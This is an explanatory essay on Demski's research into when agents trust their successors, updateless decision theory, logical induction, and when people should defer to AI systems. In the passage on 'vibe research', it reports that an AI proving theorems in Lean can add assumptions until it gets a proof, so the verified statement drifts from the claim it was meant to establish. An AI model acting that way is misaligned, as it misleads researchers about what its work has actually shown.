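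This satisfies the Vingean principle. The AI knows the rule by which it will decide in the storm, and it concludes from the rule that interfering would gain nothing, without working out what it will do. In the button problem, the condition that fails is Action Coordination. At q = 0.2, red looks best by itself but green belongs to the best pair, and at q = 0.9 the agent still isn't certain that the best single action belongs to the best pair.

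An appendix to *Understanding Trust* proves the theorem with a cruder coordination assumption, under which the agent's best choice would never change if it learned any one of its other responses. Even an agent that is sure it will press green both times violates this assumption, because it would switch to red if it learned that its other press was red. The main version allows this kind of dependence, and Demski and colleagues think it is the better version.

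They are frank about what remains wrong. The worst difficulty is Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent needn't know which action its calculation will select, but it must know how good that action will be, or else overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and they call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The allowance for overestimates is worth noticing, because it lets an overconfident agent satisfy the assumption as easily as a wise one. The theorem gives conditions under which an agent trusts itself, and the trust may be misplaced. (If the assumption fails by some margin, the agent prefers modifying itself by at most that margin, as *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows in an attempt to weaken it.)

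The proof also nests one expectation inside another, so the agent has to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Paul Christiano and others have developed a framework that allows this without contradiction, but no real computer could run it.

Demski and colleagues expect that they can greatly relax the restriction to changing one response at a time, though they probably can't remove it completely for an agent that learns from experience. Such an agent can't find out whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it can't see all the consequences in a finite time.

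All three theorems show only that the agent does not *strictly* prefer to modify itself. Indifference is still possible, and Theorem 1 guarantees it, because every self-modifying policy ties with its effective version. An agent that broke ties by tossing a coin could rewrite itself without contradicting any of the theorems. A rule that broke ties against self-modification would prevent this, but the rule would also have to tile.

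*Understanding Trust* artificially separates self-modifying actions from all others and assumes their effects are known with certainty. Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, written for the 2025 ILIAD conference, addresses this by having the agent assign every action some probability of disrupting its computation. This better matches the situation of a real grid controller, which might knock out its own data centre by rerouting power, without intending to modify itself. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement.

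### Which problems are a fair test?

All of this matters less to someone who thinks an agent should refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Some of Demski's friends were unconvinced by UDT. One way to resist it is to hold that evidential and causal decision theory identify the best action while UDT identifies the best policy, so the theories answer different questions and don't conflict. In *Coherent Care*, which he published on 27 February 2026, Demski argues against this view by asking what it means to put an agent into a decision problem.

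He compares two well-known cases. In Transparent Newcomb, Omega shows the agent two transparent boxes. The small one always contains money. Omega fills the large one only if the agent would leave the small one behind on seeing the large one full. Under causal or evidential decision theory, an agent takes both boxes whatever it sees, so it never finds the large box full. In Smoking Lesion, a genetic lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer, while smoking is harmless and pleasant. Under causal decision theory, an agent smokes. But if everyone in a population follows causal decision theory, they all smoke whether or not they have the lesion, so smoking is no evidence of cancer among them and the story's statistics can't be true of them.

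Both stories thus seem to describe situations that some agents could never be in. Demski's intuition is that Transparent Newcomb is nevertheless well defined and Smoking Lesion is defective. To explain the difference, he defines a decision problem as a function whose input is an entire decision procedure and whose output is what happens. It can run the procedure on several situations, including hypothetical ones, but it has no access to the procedure's source code. (This builds in much the same fairness as the theorems assume, because only choices can affect the outcome.)

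One can then check whether the beliefs supplied to the procedure are true of the resulting world. *Coherent Care* defines observation calibration as the requirement that these beliefs match the true probabilities given what the agent observes, except where the observation has no chance of really occurring. Transparent Newcomb passes under this exception if the agent always takes both boxes, because such an agent sees a full large box only in Omega's imagination. An agent who follows causal decision theory really does face the choice in Smoking Lesion and has false beliefs about what smoking indicates, so that problem fails.

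One commenter had the opposite intuition, that the correlation in Smoking Lesion is loose enough to leave some freedom, whereas with a perfect and honest predictor, taking both boxes when both are full isn't an available action. Another pointed out that the essay recommends leaving the small box even when the large one is empty, although in the problem as stated Omega asks only about the case where it is full. The commenter is right that an agent who sees an empty large box should take the small one, since refusing it would not affect what Omega does. Demski notes that Omega could consider either case or both, and thinks the differences matter little on most theories, but here they change what an updateless agent should do.

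A stricter standard, subjective-state calibration, is more favourable to updating on what one sees. Under it, an agent's beliefs must also be accurate across the occasions when Omega merely imagines the agent. The agent may then believe only that it sees *what appears to be* a full box, and must allow that it may exist in Omega's imagination. With these beliefs, an agent that updates can often make the same choice as an updateless one. Demski leans towards observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, though he could imagine concluding that the two are equally general.

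If one accepts observation calibration and scores procedures by their average results, UDT does best on each problem. But it needs a prior, which the problem doesn't specify, while causal and evidential decision theory need only the agent's present beliefs (plus causal information, for the causal theory). Demski considers the need for a prior a real drawback, particularly when the trustor and trustee are a human and an AI who may not share a set of concepts, let alone a prior.

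The philosopher David Lewis would have rejected the demand for calibration, because he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational and don't fully know themselves. Demski answers that nobody designs flaws into an agent on purpose. He admits that real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances, but would drop the demand only in exchange for guarantees about what an agent learns over time.

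His remaining argument against the truce is that an agent is a collection of decisions with a common purpose, so good advice shouldn't set them against each other. But he allows that an agent might refuse to pay Omega because it cares only about the real world, whichever that is, and not about the one where the coin landed tails. Its selves in the two worlds then want different things, so refusing need not be a failure of coordination. Demski says he hasn't fully worked this out.

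### Agents that settle into distrust

A common purpose may not be enough to prevent bad outcomes. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, an essay written at MATS under the mentorship of the AI researcher Richard Ngo, treats an agent at successive moments as separate players in a game. The players all want the same total reward, with later rewards discounted, and each picks the best action given its beliefs about what its successors will do. The essay describes an agent that does badly forever even though every player does this and has correct beliefs. The essay's human example is Dean, who works late every night because he doesn't trust tomorrow's Dean to work hard even after a good night's sleep.

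For example, suppose the agent can earn 0, 1 or 2 each day, and each day counts for nine-tenths as much as the day before. Its habit is to take 1 every day, but if it ever does otherwise, it takes 0 from then on. Keeping to the habit is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Taking 2 today is worth only 2, because the agent would take 0 every day afterwards. So today's self is right to take 1, although taking 2 every day would be worth 20.

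Game theorists would object that the threat isn't credible. Once someone has broken the habit, a self who expects only zeros afterwards would get more by taking 2 that day than by carrying out the punishment. The essay accepts this for agents that reconsider at every step, but points out that people do carry out punishments even when it leaves them worse off. It conjectures that a shared identity, such as seeing oneself as a recovering alcoholic, can take the place of trust by giving the self at every moment the same pattern to respect. The essay describes this as a generalisation of UDT 1.0, but contains no theorem yet.

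The agent that takes 1 every day is directly relevant to Theorem 3 because of the limit on self-modification. If today's self can force only one later choice, it has no reason to do so, because forcing a single 2 would break the habit and bring on the zeros, and the agent would lose more than it gained. By Demski's definition, the agent then trusts its successors, even though it takes 1 only because it fears them. If it could rewrite all its later choices together, it would do so immediately and double its reward.

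## Trust when computation is limited

Theorem 3 assumes that an agent knows how good its next choice will be before making it. An agent that immediately saw every consequence of its beliefs could know this, but no real agent sees them all. A grid controller can have a complete model of its network and still not know whether closing a switch will overload a line until it has done the calculation. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of ignorance, because it requires an agent to be certain of whatever follows logically from what it already knows. Demski calls this ignorance computational uncertainty, and a tiling theorem for agents that could be built has to account for it.

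Reflective oracles avoid the problem without solving it. A program could ask such an oracle what the program itself will output and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, so that the program outputs each value half the time. But using these oracles means giving up the Vingean principle, and they also need a kind of computation that doesn't appear feasible in our universe, as Demski notes in his 2024 call, *Seeking Collaborators*.

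### A market in mathematical statements

Demski starts instead from logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. It relaxes the Dutch book argument, a standard defence of the laws of probability. If an agent's probabilities break those laws, a bookmaker can offer it bets that it will accept and that together are certain to lose it money. As Demski and colleagues point out, this is a fair test only if the bookmaker knows no more than the agent. A bookmaker who has done a long calculation can win money from an agent that hasn't, but this doesn't show that the agent is irrational. Logical induction therefore requires only that no strategy that is short to describe and quick to compute can exploit the agent.

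One can picture the agent as a market that sells shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true, so its price is the agent's probability for that statement. The traders are programs, and a theorem prover gradually settles the statements. A logical inductor sets its prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose a market sells shares in many statements of the form "this digit of π is a 7", each about a digit too remote to calculate on the day of trading. A share pays $1 if its statement is true, and every share is priced at 20 cents. If one digit in ten is a 7, a trader who sells a share in each statement will gain 20 cents nine times out of ten and lose 80 cents the tenth time, for an average profit of 10 cents a share. This profit disappears only if the price settles near 10 cents, a sensible probability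 for a digit nobody has calculated. Similar pressure improves an inductor's beliefs about its own prices, and Theorem 3 needs beliefs of that kind. By 2024 a colleague of Demski's had a limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction.

### Acting on a terrible prior

The inductor's guarantee concerns the long run. Early prices can be almost anything, because the inductor has done little computation. This does little lasting harm to an agent that updates, since better prices replace the bad ones. A UDT agent, however, does what it would have committed to under its prior. If that prior is the first day's prices, the agent is bound by basically arbitrary commitments.

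Demski and colleagues illustrate the behavior they want instead with a variation on counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin is biased, and every bias from always-tails to always-heads is equally likely. Before the toss that counts, Omega lets the agent watch some demonstration tosses. As before, Omega asks for $10 on heads, and on tails it may pay $100, depending on what the agent would have done on heads.

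In Version A, Omega considers what the agent would have done after seeing the same demonstration. Let h be the probability of heads given those tosses. A policy of paying is then worth

100(1 − h) − 10h

and refusing is worth nothing. Paying is better when 100 is greater than 110h, which means when h is below 10/11, or about 91 percent. With every bias equally likely, h after n heads in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2). So the agent pays after eight straight heads, is indifferent after nine and refuses after ten.

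In Version B, Omega ignores which demonstration the agent saw. If the coin lands tails, Omega pays $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying across all the demonstrations it might have seen. Under UDT, the agent should now pay regardless of what the demonstration showed.

The case of ten straight heads shows why. Before the demonstration, the chance of ten heads followed by an eleventh is 1/12, so a commitment to pay $10 in that case has an expected cost of 83 cents. In Version A, the commitment earns money only if ten heads are followed by tails. The chance of that is 1/132, so the expected gain is 76 cents and the commitment isn't worth making. In Version B, if Omega weights each demonstration by how often it precedes heads, the commitment raises Omega's chance of paying by 1/6. The coin lands tails half the time, so the expected gain is $8.33.

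UDT 1.1 thus uses the demonstration when Omega's reasoning does, and otherwise ignores it. Demski and colleagues generalise this by splitting an expected utility into branches, one for each possible observation o:

E(u | φ) = Σ p(o | φ) E(u | φ, o)

Here φ is a choice the agent might make on seeing one particular observation, such as "shed load if there is a storm warning". Suppose this choice has almost no effect on outcomes in the other branches, or on how likely each branch is. Then every term except the one for the storm warning stays nearly fixed, and the best choice is the one that looks best given the warning. So a UDT agent acts as if it had updated unless it sees a good reason not to.

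Demski and colleagues want the same for the results of thinking. A controller that has finished a load calculation should normally use the answer, even if its first-day beliefs would have committed it to something else. But the controller uses those same early beliefs to judge whether a choice affects other branches, and if they are bad enough, it may always find a reason not to update. So they look for extra conditions on the prior that would rule this out.

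When an agent learns by thinking, its beliefs change although nothing new has reached its sensors, so it is unclear what counts as an observation. Demski and colleagues treat the agent's entire list of beliefs as the observation, so a policy specifies what to do in each possible state of belief. UDT then needs a probability for each such state. But at any finite time an inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities is far longer than any of those statements, so the inductor has no probability for it.

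Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian logical induction fills this gap. It leaves the prices of "small" statements, the ones traders deal in, roughly unchanged, and it can choose prices for the "large" ones without making the market exploitable. It chooses them so that tomorrow's price list counts as evidence. Conditional on tomorrow's list pricing a conjecture at 0.8, today's probability for the conjecture is 0.8. Today's price must also equal the probability-weighted average of tomorrow's possible prices. If today's price is 0.5 and tomorrow's will be either 0.8 or 0.3, the inductor must give the first a probability of 0.4, because 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. Moving from one day's prices to the next is then a Bayesian update on the new list. These conditions are still too weak, because an inductor can also meet them by assigning probability 1 to tomorrow's prices being the same as today's,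 in which case any change has probability 0.

An agent using UDT also has to judge statements about what would follow from taking a given action in a given state of belief, and these statements are large too. Demski and colleagues propose that the expected values of two quantities should add up to the expected value of their sum, and that an agent confident that something holds for every x should be confident that it holds for each particular x, however long the statement is. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would allow a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0, but they haven't proved one.

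### Learning against committing

Martín Soto, who proposed the second of these conditions, had worked with Demski in 2023 on a version of UDT for logical inductors. They produced one, but Demski and colleagues describe it as not very good, and the work led to no tiling theorem. In 2024 Soto concluded, more pessimistically, that updatelessness involves a trade-off that no clever formalism is likely to remove.

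Suppose Omega's coin is the parity of the trillionth digit of π. An agent that expects this game does better if it doesn't let the digit affect its choice, because then its selves in the "even" and "odd" cases act together. But the digit might be useful for something else, and the agent faces the same tradeoff with every fact it could learn. Soto argues that the agent can't avoid the tradeoff by learning everything and deciding afterwards which facts to use. That decision either depends on all the facts, in which case the agent has updated, or doesn't, in which case the agent is still updateless.

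The trade-off matters most when agents bargain. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If a driver waits to see what the other does, anyone who knows this can force it to swerve. An updateless driver commits to going straight because its early beliefs suggest that the other will probably give way. If both drivers reason like this, they crash. Even thinking about the opponent is risky because it lets the opponent's likely behaviour influence one's own, so each driver has an incentive to commit before it has thought much. Demski had described the same race to decide first, in which agents make their decisions in ignorance.

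Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to avoid information. On this view, learning means responding to new facts as one's past self would have wanted, and an agent that does so can't be harmed by knowing more. This seems right as a reply to the fear of learning, but it doesn't help a driver whose past self committed to going straight because of foolish beliefs about other drivers. Soto's framework with Demski left open what an agent should update on. The rule "update unless there is a good reason not to" also leaves this open, because it doesn't specify which reasons are good.

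### When one reasoner should defer to another

Demski has since given these questions lower priority. His MATS page says he now models agents that do update, to get closer to what happens in frontier AI labs. He represents human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second. He worked on this with Anson Berns in 2026. Demski also hopes the work will help with feedback on moral questions, where the people training an AI are often unsure of the answer.

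Their criterion comes from *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021). A commenter had recommended this criterion to Demski in place of endorsement. Endorsement requires Bob to adopt Alice's exact probability once he learns it. Dorst and colleagues show that this fails if Alice is *modest*, meaning that she isn't certain what her own probabilities are. Once Bob learns her opinions, he is certain that she holds them, but she isn't, so he can't adopt her opinions exactly. A reasoner with limited computing power may well be modest, since working out its own probabilities also takes computation.

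Total trust asks for less. Bob totally trusts Alice if, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E_Bob(X | E_Alice(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

In words, if Bob learns that Alice expects a quantity to be at least t, he expects it to be at least t too.

Suppose engineers think a power line is equally likely to hold or fail. They know that their AI gives "hold" a probability of 0.9 if the line is going to hold and 0.2 if it is going to fail. If they learn that the AI's probability is at least 0.9, they become certain that the line will hold. Their own probability is then 1 rather than 0.9, so they don't endorse the AI's probability. But Dorst and colleagues prove that, with these numbers, the engineers have total trust in the AI for every quantity that depends on whether the line holds. Suppose someone then offers a bet that pays $1 for a right guess and costs $1 for a wrong one. The engineers expect to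 break even if they guess for themselves. They expect to win $1 if they let the AI guess, because it guesses right in both cases.

Dorst and colleagues' central theorem is that Bob totally trusts Alice exactly when he would be willing to let her make any decision for him, given that they want the same things. To see why trust is necessary, suppose the engineers lack it. Whenever the AI expects a repair plan to prevent at least 10 hours of blackout, the engineers, on learning this, expect it to prevent only 8. If the AI has to choose between the plan and an option certain to prevent just under 10 hours, it will pick the plan in exactly those cases, so the engineers would rather choose the certain option themselves. Total trust is close to Demski's definition of trust, since it means that the engineers never prefer to replace the AI's choice with a fixed one of their own.

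Shared goals are a large assumption when the trustee is an AI. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption and ask when a person would still let an AI make every decision. When the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values, and the range of possible decisions is rich enough, the person would do so only if learning what the AI believes and wants would make them share its preferences between actions, which requires near-perfect alignment.

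Trusting it with one kind of decision can require much less. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she always opens it, she earns 2 on average. Bob learns one of the values that isn't in the box, so if he shared her goals, he would earn her 2.33 on average. But he values each outcome at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal chance, so he sometimes opens bad boxes and leaves good ones shut. That lowers her average to 1.92, which is less than the 2 she earns alone, so she should decide for herself. (Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a scoring rule instead of these averages, though their total for Bob omits two of his correct choices.) If Bob's information were slightly better or his values slightly closer to hers, she should let him decide.

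An AI may also have options that its users lack. Herrmann and colleagues note that Alice could sensibly delegate even to someone trying to minimise her payoff, if the worst of his options were better for her than the best of her own. But extra options can also make delegation more dangerous, if some of them are terrible.

### Proofs that nobody has read

Demski and Berns set out to translate these results to logical inductors and then test specific proposals for trustworthy AI against the criterion. Berns concentrated on negative results and Demski on positive ones. Over about two months, Demski did most of the mathematics in conversation with Claude Opus 4.8, sometimes asking GPT-5.5 for a second opinion. He calls this method "vibe research". He told Claude to verify everything in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

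Demski had not read the Lean proofs or even the theorem statements. He asked the AI how each proof had gone and whether it formalised the claim, and studied the arguments as he would in an ordinary paper. Several times this exposed a big gap between the claim and what Lean had verified, and he expects that more remain. Lean guarantees that the verified statement follows from its assumptions. But an AI trying to produce a theorem can add assumptions until it can prove one, and Lean can't check whether the result is a good model of people and AI systems. Demski wasn't sure that he had worked faster than he would have by hand, though he felt that Claude had passed a tipping point and that he could now keep making progress. He released the chats and summaries for others to build on, and planned to write up the results himself once he understood them.

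He also listed limits that would remain even if every proof were correct. The agents in the model take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so by the standard of his earlier work they would want to modify themselves. The model also leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies. If an AI's forecast of a blackout leads everyone to charge their batteries at once, the forecast may cause the blackout, and its accuracy is then a poor reason to trust the AI. Finally, the scheme covers only outer alignment, the choice of what to train an AI to aim at. It does not ensure that the trained AI will have that aim.

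### People who don't know what they want

In 2024 Demski could imagine someone solving the whole problem of computational uncertainty without learning much about when people should trust AI. He thought the problem mainly concerned AIs trusting AIs, with values fixed from the start. *Seeking Collaborators* therefore outlined further stages.

The next step was to let the humans be uncertain of their own values. In assistance games, the existing models of an AI that learns what people want, the AI is uncertain but the people already know. Demski hoped to do better by building on "open-minded updatelessness", in which an agent aligns itself with a prior that it doesn't yet know. He wanted to extend this to unknown values, so that an AI could defer to what people would want in a situation even when they can't yet say. He suspected that this would solve the problem of corrigibility. Soto doubts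 that open-mindedness removes the trade-off between learning and committing, and thinks it only helps identify which partial commitments are safest.

Demski then considered AIs that serve several people with conflicting values. Andrew Critch had shown that the outcome in this case is Pareto-optimal, meaning no one can do better without someone else doing worse. That is a weak guarantee, because giving one person everything can also be Pareto-optimal. Demski also wanted fairness and an assurance that the outcome wouldn't be catastrophic by anyone's values. He had to consider people who misstate their values to get a better deal, too. His idea was to take the market behind logical induction and give its traders their own values in addition to beliefs.

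Critch's model also assumes that the AI and the people it serves describe the world with the same concepts. An AI that learns faster than its users may develop concepts they lack. Endorsement and total trust then don't apply directly, because both compare two opinions about the same quantity. Demski called his ideas about this problem murky. One was to let new stocks enter the market, so that a reasoner could assign prices to things it previously had no words for.
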